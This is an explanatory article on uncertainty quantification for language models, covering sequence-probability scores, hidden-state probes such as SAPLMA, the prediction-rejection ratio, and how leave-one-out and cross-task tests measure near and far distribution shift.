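# Leave-one-out and cross-task tests of how uncertainty methods transfer under near and far distribution shift

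## What does an uncertainty method learn, and how is it scored?

Uncertainty quantification for language models is the study of how to tell which of a model's answers are likely to be wrong. A large language model writes false answers as fluently as true ones, so readers can't easily spot errors from the text alone. An uncertainty method gives each answer a number, higher when the answer is more likely to be wrong, and whoever runs the model can then withhold the doubtful answers or pass the questions to a person. Some methods compute this number from probabilities the model already produces. Others learn it from a collection of graded answers. The learned methods tend to do well on questions similar to those in the collection. Researchers disagree about how well they do on other kinds of questions, and much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they count as another kind.

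Asking a model how sure it is does not reliably show whether its answer is right. In *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models*, Shorinwa, Mei and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for the lowest temperature ever recorded in Antarctica. The model gives a definitive but wrong answer and, when pressed, claims to be "100% confident". A more controlled version, P(True), has the model check its own answer and uses the probability it assigns to the word "True" as the measure of confidence. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024) found P(True) mostly no better than chance on two open models of 7 and 12 billion parameters, but note that larger models may do better.

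Suppose a model answers five trivia questions and gets three right. Its accuracy is 60% if the user keeps every answer, and 100% if the user rejects the two wrong ones. The user doesn't know which answers are wrong, so they have to sort the answers by uncertainty and reject the most uncertain first. A good method ranks the two wrong answers as the most uncertain.

### Uncertainty from the model's own probabilities

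A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and at each step it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer gives the probability of the whole answer:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(last token | x, all earlier tokens)

Here x is the question and y the answer. Maximum sequence probability, or MSP, turns this into an uncertainty score with one subtraction:

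U(x) = 1 − P(y | x)

A three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 has a sequence probability of 0.684, and so an uncertainty of 0.316. MSP is unsupervised, meaning it needs no graded answers. Other unsupervised methods sample several answers to the same question and measure how much they disagree, which requires extra runs of the model.

MSP penalizes long answers. If every token has a probability of 0.95, a two-token sequence has a probability of 0.90 and a forty-token sequence has a probability of 0.13, so the longer answer looks far more uncertain even though every token is equally probable. Rare words also lower the score. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, report that one model gave the false sentence "Humans don't need water" a probability about 400,000 times that of a longer true sentence about water being essential.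 The comparison is somewhat unfair because the two sentences are not competing answers to the same question, and Azaria and Mitchell acknowledge that probability can help to choose between similar sentences.

MSP is hard to outperform on short answers. Vashurin and colleagues grouped outputs by length and scored each method on a scale where 1 means a perfect ordering and 0 means chance. MSP scored 0.71 on outputs of one or two characters and 0.26 on outputs of more than 210 characters.

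### Learning from graded answers

A supervised method learns from graded answers. The best-known example is Azaria and Mitchell's SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). Each layer of a language model represents every token as a list of numbers, called the token's hidden state. The two models Azaria and Mitchell studied each had 32 layers, with 4,096 numbers per layer. They conjectured that these numbers differ systematically between true and false statements, in which case a small network could learn to tell the two apart. A network that predicts correctness from a language model's internal activations is called a probe.

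Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained over 2,000 probes to test how they perform on unfamiliar data.

1. Collect answers. The language model answers 1,800 prompts for which a reference answer exists.
2. Grade them. A correctness function, which is a rule for comparing an answer with its reference, gives each answer a grade.
3. Extract hidden states. For every token of the answer, record the hidden state at the model's middle layer.
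4. Average them. Answers vary in length and the network needs an input of fixed size, so the hidden states of all the answer's tokens become one averaged list.
5. Train the network. Layers of 256, 128 and 64 units learn to predict the grade from the averaged list.

Once trained, the network needs no reference answers. It takes the averaged hidden state of a new answer and predicts a grade, and a low predicted grade means high uncertainty. The network is much smaller than the language model, so it adds little computation.

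The original differed in some details. Azaria and Mitchell used only the final word's hidden state, and their labels were true or false. They were unsure which layer to use, but expected the last layer to encode mainly the next token and the early layers to encode low-level features of the text, so they tried five layers from the middle upwards. The middle layer did best for one of their models and the 20th for the other. *LUMOS* (2026), a study of how knowledge passes from training data into a model's answers, still uses SAPLMA and still picks whichever layer does best on a held-out development set.

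The network has learned which patterns in the hidden states go with high grades in the training examples. Those patterns may or may not indicate when the model is wrong on other kinds of questions. With 4,096 inputs, the first layer alone has over a million weights, and 1,800 examples are not many for estimating them. If most of the wrong answers in the training set concerned obscure footballers, the network could score well there by detecting football, but it would then be useless on chemistry.

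Azaria and Mitchell addressed part of this worry by shuffling the true and false labels at random and retraining the probe. It reached only 62.5% accuracy on its training data, against 86.4% with the real labels, so it could not simply memorise the examples and must have found some real regularity in the correctly labelled ones. Shuffling cannot show whether that regularity concerns truth or only the statements at hand, so they also tested each probe on a topic absent from its training set.

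### Why only one kind of method has training data to outgrow

A probe has its own training distribution, in addition to the text the language model learned from. Replacing its 1,800 training examples changes its weights, and so changes the score it gives the same answer. It therefore makes sense to test a probe both on data similar to its training data and on data from a different task.

MSP has no weights to fit, so its scores depend only on the language model and the test questions. Stacey and colleagues trained probes in five settings, ranging from training on examples from the test dataset itself to training on a single dataset from a different task. MSP scored 0.57 with Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over three short-answer datasets, and this figure is the same in all five columns of their results. A learned method that averages below 0.57 with the same model and datasets does worse than a method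 that needs no training.

MSP's score stays the same when the training data changes because MSP uses none, but a change in the test data can still make it fail. With the same language model, its score on three datasets with longer answers was −0.01, which is chance level.

The two kinds of method are also not entirely distinct. Vashurin and colleagues list several density-based methods, which measure how far a new input lies from a set of earlier examples. Such a method can work without grades but still depend on which examples are in the set. In *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025) train a regression on such distances to predict graded quality, which makes their method supervised.

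### Where the grades come from

Grades can come from human annotators, but at the scale of these experiments a program usually assigns them. Four correctness functions recur in this literature:

- Exact match gives 1 if the answer and the reference are the same text and 0 otherwise.
- ROUGE-L measures how much wording the answer and the reference share in the same order.
- AlignScore uses a small language model, trained to check whether one text supports another, and returns a number on a continuous scale.
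- A judging model is a large language model that awards the mark itself; Stacey and colleagues use GPT-5 and allow it to give partial credit.

All four misgrade some answers. Exact match marks a correct answer wrong if it comes with an explanation. Adding the word "not" barely changes a ROUGE-L score, so an answer that contradicts the reference can still score high. Since a probe learns to predict grades, it can also learn the grader's mistakes. Researchers use the correctness function again when they test the trained probe, and changing it can change their conclusion about how well the probe transfers.

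### The prediction-rejection ratio

The scale on which MSP scored 0.57 is the prediction-rejection ratio, or PRR. It measures how much a user gains by rejecting answers in the order that a method recommends. *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026), a study of programs that convert sentences into graphs of their meaning, sets out the computation step by step. Sort the answers by uncertainty. Reject a share of them, the most uncertain first, and take the average grade of those that remain. Repeat for every possible share, and the averages trace a curve. Call the area under that curve A. Then

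PRR = (A(method) − A(random)) / (A(ideal) − A(random))

where "random" means rejecting answers in random order, and "ideal" means rejecting the worst answers first.

In the example of five trivia answers, three are correct. The ideal order rejects the two wrong answers before any right ones. Random rejection leaves accuracy at 0.6 on average, however many answers are rejected. An imperfect method might reject a wrong answer, then a right one, then the other wrong one, then a right one. With so few answers, the mean of the five accuracies, from zero rejections to four, can stand in for the area.

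| Order of rejection | None rejected | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Random, on average | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wrong, right, wrong, right | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The imperfect method gains about 0.203 over random rejection, and the ideal order gains 0.27. The method's PRR is therefore 0.203 / 0.27, or about 0.75, which means that misplacing one answer out of five lost a quarter of the possible gain.

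A PRR of 1 means that the method does as well as the ideal order, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. Below 0, rejecting answers at random would work better. Scores can fall below −1. In this example, a method that rejected all three right answers first would score about −1.16. On short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.63 when its training examples came from the test dataset's own training data, slightly ahead of MSP. With Gemma-2-9B, SAPLMA scored 0.58 and MSP scored 0.64. On longer answers from Llama, SAPLMA scored only 0.32, but this was still well above MSP's −0.01.

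*ReDAct* (2026), a study of when language-model agents should defer, computes PRR only up to 50% rejection instead of over the whole curve, arguing that rejecting too much artificially inflates quality. In the five-answer example, stopping after two rejections leaves three points to average, which lowers the same imperfect method's PRR from 0.75 to 0.39. PRR values from papers with different stopping points are therefore not comparable.

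### What PRR leaves out

Many papers instead report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC requires every answer to be labelled right or wrong, whereas PRR can use intermediate grades, such as those from AlignScore, directly. Computing AUROC from AlignScore therefore requires a cut-off, and Vashurin and colleagues say these have been chosen so arbitrarily that results from different papers can't be compared.

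The two measures can also disagree when every grade is 0 or 1. Two more orders for the five answers are (right, wrong, wrong, right, right) and (wrong, right, right, wrong, right). Both have an AUROC of 0.67, because in each, four of the six pairs of a wrong and a right answer are in the proper order. Their PRRs are 0.57 and 0.38. The second PRR is lower because that order keeps a wrong answer until only two answers are left, when one error halves the accuracy.

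Dividing by the ideal gain puts models of different accuracy on one scale. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR partly because this division makes it resilient to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. But when nearly all answers are right, the score depends on where the method ranks the few wrong ones. Because such an imbalance makes PRR more variable, Stacey and colleagues let their judging model give partial credit. On SciQ, a set of science questions, a judge restricted to right or wrong marked 93% of answers right.

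A method is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often answers are right. Among answers with a predicted 80% chance of being right, for example, about 80% are right. PRR does not measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score, or adding the same amount to all of them, leaves PRR unchanged.

Azaria and Mitchell tested their probes on 245 sentences that the language model had written itself. Of these, 48.6% were true, but the probes classified about 70% as true. With a cut-off of 0.5, the probe on the last layer was right 62% of the time. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to find a better cut-off, about 0.87, which raised accuracy on the rest to 71%. The probe's scores had been too high for a cut-off of 0.5, but changing the cut-off left the ranking of the sentences the same. PRR and AUROC depend only on that ranking,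 so neither would have detected the problem.

A user who wants to reject the most doubtful tenth of a batch only needs scores that rank the answers well, but rejecting every answer with more than a 20% chance of error also requires calibrated scores. Vashurin and colleagues show how to calibrate scores without changing the ranking, by fitting a rising curve that converts raw scores into expected quality. Fitting the curve requires graded answers, so even MSP then depends on training data that may not resemble the questions it is later used on.

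## What makes a distribution shift near or far?

Training data can differ from the questions a method later meets in several ways, and they do not all do the same damage. For a probe, each graded answer is a pair: the hidden state h, which is the probe's input, and the grade c. If c is simply right or wrong, the probability of meeting a given pair is

P(h, c) = P(h) × P(c | h)

A distribution shift is any change in P(h, c) between the training data and the test data, where h is an answer's hidden state and c is whether the answer is right. The change can be in how often different hidden states occur, P(h), in how likely an answer with a given hidden state is to be right, P(c | h), or in both.

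### What can change between training and test

The inputs can change. Among the six datasets on which Stacey and colleagues test their probes, answers average 1.5 words in SciQ (science questions), 2.3 in TriviaQA (trivia) and 37.1 in PubMedQA (biomedical questions), while summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles average 54.4. A probe trained on TriviaQA learns from hidden states averaged over a few tokens, but for a news summary it receives an average over dozens. Statisticians call a change in P(h) alone covariate shift. It would not harm a probe that had learned P(c | h) exactly, but real probes learn an approximation, which can be badly wrong for inputs unlike any in the training set.

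The share of wrong answers can also change. The right-or-wrong judge marked 93% of SciQ answers right, but only 62.5% of TriviaQA answers. Suppose nothing else differed, so the hidden states of right answers were distributed the same way on both datasets, and likewise for wrong answers. A probe trained on TriviaQA gives some answer an 80% chance of being right, or odds of 4 to 1. The overall odds of a right answer are 62.5 to 37.5 on TriviaQA and 93 to 7 on SciQ, about eight times higher. By Bayes' theorem, the same hidden state on SciQ implies odds of about 32 to 1, or a 97% chance. The probe's 80% is far too low, so a fixed cut-off will reject too many answers. The correction multiplies every answer's odds by the same factor, so this kind of shift harms calibration but doesn't change the ranking of answers.

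A change in P(c | h) can also spoil the ranking. Stacey and colleagues found that the model's answers on PubMedQA fell into two distinct groups. Some were a bare yes or no and had low AlignScores, while the others came with an explanation. A probe trained on PubMedQA could learn to treat very short answers as bad. On TriviaQA, where the questions call for very short answers, the same probe would rank good answers near the top of the rejection list.

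That example is hypothetical, but there is some direct evidence that the relation changes. Stacey and colleagues trained a linear model to predict AlignScore from the hidden states. On PubMedQA, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.35 with the real scores when they trained it on PubMedQA's own training data and −0.07 when they trained it on a pool of other datasets. They conclude that the hidden states still contain information about correctness, but that its relation to correctness "appears to change". Their caution is justified, because a linear model can also fail when the new hidden states lie outside the range of the old ones, and that too could produce a low correlation.

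### Where the words come from

The terms "near" and "far" come from research on image classifiers, where they describe a different problem. A classifier has a fixed list of classes, and it will eventually be given images that belong to none of them. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection scores how unfamiliar each incoming image is, so that the system can flag the unfamiliar ones.

In *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020) call out-of-distribution (OOD) data near when it is meaningfully similar to the familiar data and far when it is unrelated. For a system that detects medical conditions, a patient with an unusual combination of conditions would be near OOD, while the output of a completely broken sensor would be far OOD. They think near cases are more common in practice.

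*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) adopts the distinction and illustrates it with standard small-image datasets. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, whose hundred classes include mammals, flowers and vehicles, photographs of house numbers are far. Images from CIFAR-10, which has ten other classes such as cats and trucks, are near. AUROC here measures how well a detector separates unfamiliar images from familiar ones, not wrong answers from right ones. The best earlier detectors reached about 85% on the near pair and close to 99% on the far one. Fort and colleagues raised the near figure to 96% by starting from a large pre-trained model, about the same as they scored when they sorted the images themselves by eye.

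Far shifts are easier to detect than near ones, since a house number looks nothing like a flower, but one would expect them to be harder for a learned uncertainty estimate. If a system built on trivia answers receives a batch of news summaries, it succeeds as a detector by flagging every summary as unfamiliar. As an uncertainty method, it has to distinguish good summaries from bad ones, and giving them all the same high uncertainty score would yield a PRR of about 0. A detector's 99% score on far data is therefore not evidence that a probe will work on a new task.

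Even within detection, researchers label shifts as near or far by judgement. OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark, assigns a label to each dataset. *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector* (2024) reports that OpenOOD counts iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O as far for classifiers trained on ImageNet. The paper uses NINCO as its near dataset because other near datasets contain images of classes that the classifier already knows. *RankOOD* (2025) still reports near and far results separately.

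Researchers can also agree on a label for incompatible reasons. *FlowCon* (2024) treats CIFAR-10 as near for a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, reasoning that the images change but their meaning does not. Fort and colleagues call the pair near because the classes are different but similar in meaning, and Winkens and colleagues state that the two datasets share no classes.

### The five settings of ProbeDrift

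ProbeDrift, the evaluation framework that Stacey and colleagues built, applies the words to probes. It tests each probe on four question-answering datasets and two summarisation datasets. For every test dataset it trains the probe in five different settings, always on 1,800 examples. In the order that Stacey and colleagues give them, from nearest to farthest, the settings are:

| Setting | Where the training examples come from | Includes the test task? | Several datasets? |
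|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | The test dataset's own training data | Yes | No |
| Leave-one-out | A pool covering both tasks, without the test dataset | Yes | Yes |
| One same-task dataset | A single other dataset from the test task | Yes | No |
| Several different-task datasets | A mixture from the other task | No | Yes |
| One different-task dataset | A single dataset from the other task | No | No |

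Leave-one-out produces a near shift because the test dataset is new but the training pool contains related datasets, some from the same task. Training only on the other task, whether on one dataset or several, produces a far shift. Training on one dataset from the same task falls somewhere in between. Whether a shift is near or far depends on both the training data and the test data. For example, TriviaQA is near for a probe trained on a pool that includes other question-answering datasets and far for a probe trained on summaries.

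Stacey and colleagues fixed this order by design rather than by measuring the distances between datasets, and the scores do not always follow it. One step in the table depends on judgement, because moving from one same-task dataset to several different-task datasets removes the test task from the training data but adds variety. ProbeDrift's ordering places a probe trained only on medical questions nearer to trivia than one trained on a mixture of summaries. This is plausible if the task matters most, but if variety matters more, the two settings should be swapped.

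The five settings differ only in the probe's training data, so for a given test dataset, the language model's answers and their grades are the same in all of them. This is a clear advantage of the design, because if a probe scores 0.6 in one setting and 0.3 in another, harder test questions cannot explain the difference.

### Shifts graded by subject

*Functional-Level Uncertainty Quantification for Calibrated Fine-Tuning on LLMs* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) keeps the training data fixed and changes the test. Its method, UQ4CT, trains the language model further on a new dataset and teaches it a confidence score at the same time, rather than adding a probe to a finished model. The added parameters form several small modules, and a router sets how much each one is used for a given question. The confidence score is the weight the router puts on its two preferred modules. UQ4CT trains this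 score towards 1 when the answer is right and towards 0 when it is wrong.

Niu and colleagues train on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions. They test "smaller" shifts on the two halves of ARC, another set of general science questions, and "larger" shifts on computer science, engineering, law and health questions from the MMLU benchmark. They distinguish the two by subject matter. ARC resembles OpenBookQA, though it is harder and more varied, while the MMLU questions require specialist knowledge.

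The measure of success is expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy. With UQ4CT it was 3.3 percentage points on OpenBookQA, 3.6 on both halves of ARC, and between 10.8 and 18.1 on the four MMLU subjects. The distinction between smaller and larger shifts therefore seems meaningful. But accuracy also fell, from 88% on OpenBookQA to 45% on law and at most 61% on the other three subjects, so part of the larger error may come from harder questions. The confidence score did respond somewhat to the difficulty, but not enough to prevent the larger error. Expected calibration error cannot be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so average confidence must have dropped from at least 85% on OpenBookQA to at most 64% on law.

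The subject labels also leave out the task, which is multiple-choice question answering in every test in this series. The training data is always one dataset, so on ProbeDrift's scale both the smaller and the larger shifts would count as training on one same-task dataset. A method could pass all of Niu and colleagues' larger-shift tests without being tested on a different task, such as summarization.

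### Measured distances

One could avoid these judgements by measuring how far the test data lies from the training data. The usual measure is the Mahalanobis distance. For a hidden state h it is

d(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here μ is the average of the training hidden states, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction and which of their components rise and fall together. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row. If each hidden state were a single number, the formula would reduce to the distance from the average divided by the standard deviation.

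Mahalanobis distance differs from ordinary distance because it divides by the spread of the data. Suppose the hidden states had only two numbers, uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A new point 10 units from the average along the first number has a Mahalanobis distance of 1, which is ordinary, but a point 10 units away along the second has a distance of 10, far outside anything in the training data. Fort and colleagues use a version with a separate average for each class and a shared covariance matrix, and count an image as unfamiliar if it is far from even the closest class.

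For probes, a covariance matrix estimated from 1,800 examples of 4,096-dimensional hidden states has no inverse, because 1,800 points cannot vary in 4,096 independent directions. Using the formula therefore requires first compressing the hidden states or adjusting the matrix.

The distance also depends on the model whose features are used to measure it. Fort and colleagues trained different image models on CIFAR-100 and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect CIFAR-10 images. AUROC ranged from 82% to 96% across models, even though the datasets were the same. Images of automobiles lay close to the CIFAR-100 classes in one small network but far from them in a large pre-trained one. This can happen because, as Winkens and colleagues explain, a network trained only to separate its classes may discard features it does not need for that task, including those that would distinguish unfamiliar images.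 It follows that two datasets could be near at one layer of a language model and far at another.

Winkens and colleagues call the choice of unfamiliar dataset "a subjective design choice" and propose a measure called the confusion log probability. They train five classifiers to recognise all the classes in both the familiar and unfamiliar datasets. They then average the probability that the classifiers assign to the familiar classes on new images from the unfamiliar classes, and take the logarithm. Values closer to zero indicate a nearer shift. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, leopards score −1.93 (a probability of about 15%), presumably because CIFAR-10 contains cats and dogs. Oak trees score −5.34 (about 0.5%).

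CIFAR-100 includes both leopards and oak trees, and its classes range from −7.4 to −0.8 on this measure, so a single near or far label for the whole dataset hides a lot of variation. However, the measure requires labelled examples from the unfamiliar data. It also shows how easily a classifier confuses two datasets, which is not quite what the user of a probe needs to know. A classifier might distinguish SciQ from TriviaQA perfectly because their subjects differ, but a probe would still transfer perfectly between them if wrong answers produced the same pattern in the hidden states on both.

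The opposite failure is more dangerous. If the test dataset had the same hidden states as the training dataset but with the correct and incorrect labels swapped, the Mahalanobis distance would be small, yet the probe would rank every answer backwards. No distance computed from inputs alone can detect a change in P(c | h). Detecting it requires graded answers from the test dataset, and anyone with enough of those could train the probe on them instead.

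Measured distance is still useful for individual answers. Stacey and colleagues combine a probe with MSP and rely more on MSP the further an answer is from the training data, as measured by Mahalanobis distance.

### What the five settings mix together

Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that their degrees of shift "conflate several factors that are difficult to separate". Some datasets are more diverse than others, and answer length depends on both the task and the dataset. A change of task also usually changes the domain and the difficulty. If a probe trained on news summaries fails on trivia questions, the cause could be the new task, the move from news to general knowledge, the drop in answer length from dozens of words to two, or the different share of wrong answers.

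The remedy is to average each setting over several test datasets. This reduces the effect of any one dataset's peculiarities, but it cannot remove a factor that changes whenever the task does. In all three short-answer datasets, answers average 2.5 words or fewer, and the cross-task training data for all three consists of summaries. The average over the three therefore still includes the full effect of the change in length.

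PubMedQA comes closest to separating a change in task from a change in length. It is a question-answering dataset, but its 37-word answers fall between the 21-word summaries of XSum, a set of news articles, and the 54-word summaries of CNN and the Daily Mail. For a probe trained on summaries, PubMedQA is a new task at a roughly familiar length. Its domain, biomedicine, is also new, so a failure there would still have at least two possible causes.

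## How does a leave-one-out test work, and what does it measure?

In statistics, "leave-one-out" usually means leaving out a single example. Suppose a researcher has 1,800 graded SciQ answers and wants to estimate how well a probe trained on them will do on further SciQ questions. The researcher can set one answer aside, train on the other 1,799, predict its grade, and repeat for every answer. All 1,800 probes are trained on SciQ, so the result is an in-distribution score. If SciQ's wrong answers share a quirk that no other dataset has, every probe can use it to predict grades.

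Tests of distribution shift leave out a whole dataset instead. This practice is well established in domain generalisation, a field within image classification, where a domain is a source of data with its own style or conditions. For *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a testbed of seven image datasets, each divided into domains. One dataset contains handwritten digits, and each of its domains is a different angle of rotation. They trained on all but one domain, tested on the one left out, and repeated this for every domain.

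For an uncertainty method the procedure is:

1. Assemble a pool of K datasets, and grade the language model's answers on all of them.
2. Set one dataset aside, including its training data.
3. Take the same number of graded answers from each remaining dataset, and train the method on the mixture.
4. Score the method on the test questions of the dataset set aside.
5. Put that dataset back, set aside the next one, and train again from scratch.

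The leave-one-out score is the average:

S = (PRR₁ + PRR₂ + … + PRR_K) / K

PRR₁ is a method's score on dataset 1 after training on all the other datasets, and the other terms are defined the same way. Each term comes from a different probe, so S evaluates the method of training probes rather than any particular probe.

Stacey and colleagues test on six of the ten datasets in their pool and average the scores for short and long answers separately. With Llama-3.1-8B, SAPLMA scored 0.57 on SciQ, 0.48 on TriviaQA and 0.32 on CoQA (conversational questions about a passage), which gives a short-answer average of 0.46.

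### What the average estimates

A score on a researcher's existing datasets is useful to someone else only if it helps predict performance on their data. *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning* (2017) states an assumption under which it does. The assumption is that each dataset is a sample from its own probability distribution over inputs and labels, and that these distributions are independent random draws from a wider distribution, μ. Both the inputs and their relation to the labels may differ between draws, so for a probe, both P(h) and P(c | h) can change.

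If the assumption holds, a held-out dataset stands in the same relation to the training datasets as the next dataset a user might bring. The leave-one-out score then estimates

E[PRR on a new dataset], with the new dataset and the K − 1 training datasets all drawn from μ

where E means the average over possible draws. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attach the same assumption to leaving out one domain at a time, and call the wider distribution a "meta-distribution".

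But researchers do not draw their datasets at random. Vazhentsev and colleagues describe three of theirs, CoQA, SciQ and TriviaQA, as common benchmarks in earlier work on uncertainty. A pool chosen by habit could be treated as a sample of the English-language benchmarks that researchers in this field often reuse, and a leave-one-out score would then predict performance on the next such benchmark. A hospital that wants to screen answers to patients' messages has a different kind of data, so it can't assume that the average score applies.

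The choice of datasets in the pool also affects the score. Adding a second trivia dataset would probably raise a probe's score on TriviaQA even if the method stayed the same, because the probe would have training data more similar to TriviaQA.

In a test on rotated digits, the six domains are rotations of 0, 15, 30, 45, 60 and 75 degrees. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one of the four middle angles, the training data included angles on both sides of it, and accuracy was about 99%. Holding out 0 or 75 degrees left training angles on only one side, and accuracy fell to 95.6% and 96.7% respectively. The average over all six was 98.0%, which is a reasonable estimate for a digit rotated by 40 degrees but probably too optimistic for one rotated by 90, which is outside the range of the six domains.

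### From held-out topics to held-out datasets

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) ran an early leave-one-out test of a probe when they tested SAPLMA on a topic left out of its training data. The probe still had to classify statements as true or false, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would transfer to other tasks.

In their main experiments, Vazhentsev and colleagues trained and tested methods on the same dataset, using eleven datasets of summaries, free-form answers and multiple-choice questions. For the out-of-domain experiment, they set aside one whole dataset, took 400 graded answers from each of the others, and trained every supervised method to predict AlignScore. They reported results for five held-out datasets, on Llama-3.1-8B only. The best method by average rank was HUQ-SATRMD, which combines MSP with a learned score based on Mahalanobis distances.

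| Test dataset | MSP | HUQ-SATRMD, dataset left out | SAPLMA, dataset left out | SAPLMA, in-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SamSum (summaries of dialogues) | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| MedQUAD (medical questions) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.49 |
| TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers) | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| SciQ | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | 0.41 | 0.77 | −0.10 | 0.48 |

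These are PRRs, with answers graded by exact-match accuracy on MMLU and by AlignScore on the other datasets. SAPLMA did worse than MSP on every dataset, and worse than when it was trained on data from the same dataset. HUQ-SATRMD averaged 0.46 over the five datasets, against 0.37 for MSP. Without MMLU, that lead shrinks from 0.09 to 0.02.

Vazhentsev and colleagues noted that nothing else in the pool resembled MMLU's multiple-choice format, and took the result as a sign that HUQ-SATRMD could generalise broadly. That is a fair reading of a striking result, but it comes from only one dataset. They claim "strong generalization to out-of-domain data" in the abstract, but are more cautious in the limitations section, where they advise using the method "with care beyond the supervision domain".

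ProbeDrift's leave-one-out setting follows this protocol but uses 200 examples per dataset instead of 400, and the same pool except for GSM8k, a set of mathematical word problems. But with the same language model, SAPLMA scored 0.57 on SciQ in ProbeDrift and 0.09 in Vazhentsev and colleagues' experiment. The in-distribution scores also differed, at 0.63 and 0.39, so at least part of the disagreement must come from how each group built and trained its probe, not from the shift.

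### One label, two distances

ProbeDrift's ten datasets consist of seven for question answering and three for summarisation. When Stacey and colleagues test on SciQ, they train on 200 examples from each of the other nine:

- Question answering: CoQA, TriviaQA, MMLU, PubMedQA, MedQUAD and TruthfulQA, for a total of 1,200 examples.
- Summarisation: SamSum, XSum and CNN/Daily Mail, for a total of 600 examples.

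When SciQ is the test set, two thirds of the training data shares its task. When XSum is the test set, only SamSum and CNN/Daily Mail share its task, and they supply 400 of the 1,800 training examples, or 22%. The other 1,400 come from question answering. Both are leave-one-out tests and so count as near shift, but the training data is much closer to the test set for SciQ than for XSum.

This matters when comparing leave-one-out results with cross-task results. Switching to the cross-task test reduces the share of training data from the same task from 67% to zero for SciQ, but only from 22% to zero for XSum, because most of XSum's leave-one-out training data already came from the other task. A probe score that barely changed between the two tests would therefore be weaker evidence of robustness on XSum than on SciQ.

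Here are the training mixtures for all six test datasets, with the leave-one-out scores of SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Dataset left out | Training datasets with the same task | Examples from the same task | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 6 of 9 | 1,200 | 0.57 |
| TriviaQA | 6 of 9 | 1,200 | 0.48 |
| CoQA | 6 of 9 | 1,200 | 0.32 |
| PubMedQA | 6 of 9 | 1,200 | 0.04 |
| XSum | 2 of 9 | 400 | 0.07 |
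| CNN/Daily Mail | 2 of 9 | 400 | −0.03 |

The three short-answer datasets each have 1,200 examples from their own task, but the long-answer average combines PubMedQA, which has 1,200, with two summarisation datasets that have 400 each. The short-answer and long-answer averages therefore differ in how far the shift is as well as in answer length.

The difference in distance can't fully explain the low scores on long answers. PubMedQA scored only 0.04, even though its training pool has as many same-task examples as SciQ's and includes another medical dataset, MedQUAD. The task label is a crude measure of similarity, though. Of the six question-answering datasets used to train the probe for SciQ, only CoQA, TriviaQA and MMLU call for very short answers, so only 600 examples, a third of the total, resemble SciQ in both task and length.

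One could make the distances more equal by fixing the share of same-task data. For XSum, one would take 600 examples from each of the two other summarisation datasets and spread the remaining 600 over the question-answering datasets. But two datasets would then supply two thirds of the training data, so the mixture would be less varied than the one for SciQ.

### Overlap, tuning and small numbers

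The contents of a left-out dataset can still appear in the training data. In the usual version of the rotated-digits dataset, every domain contains the same 1,000 digits at a different angle, so a classifier tested on a digit at 30 degrees has already been trained on that digit at 15 and 45 degrees. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz regard this as leaking test data, and gave each domain its own digits. Text datasets can also overlap, for example when two draw questions or passages from the same source, so a careful tester would search the training data for shared material before training.

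Tuning can also leak information about the held-out dataset if a researcher tries several settings, such as the layer a probe uses, and keeps whichever does best on that dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection and do not consider it a valid benchmark, because it requires access to the test domain. They argue that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings.

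One valid way to choose settings is to repeat the leave-one-out procedure inside the training pool. Suppose there are ten datasets and SciQ is held out for testing. For each candidate setting, the researcher leaves out each of the other nine datasets in turn, trains a probe on the remaining eight, and averages the nine scores. The researcher then trains a new probe on all nine datasets using the setting with the best average, and tests only that probe on SciQ. Comparing 20 settings this way takes 180 probes plus the final one, or 1,810 probes if the whole process is repeated with each dataset as the test set. Training that many large models would be impractical, but probes are small enough to make it feasible.

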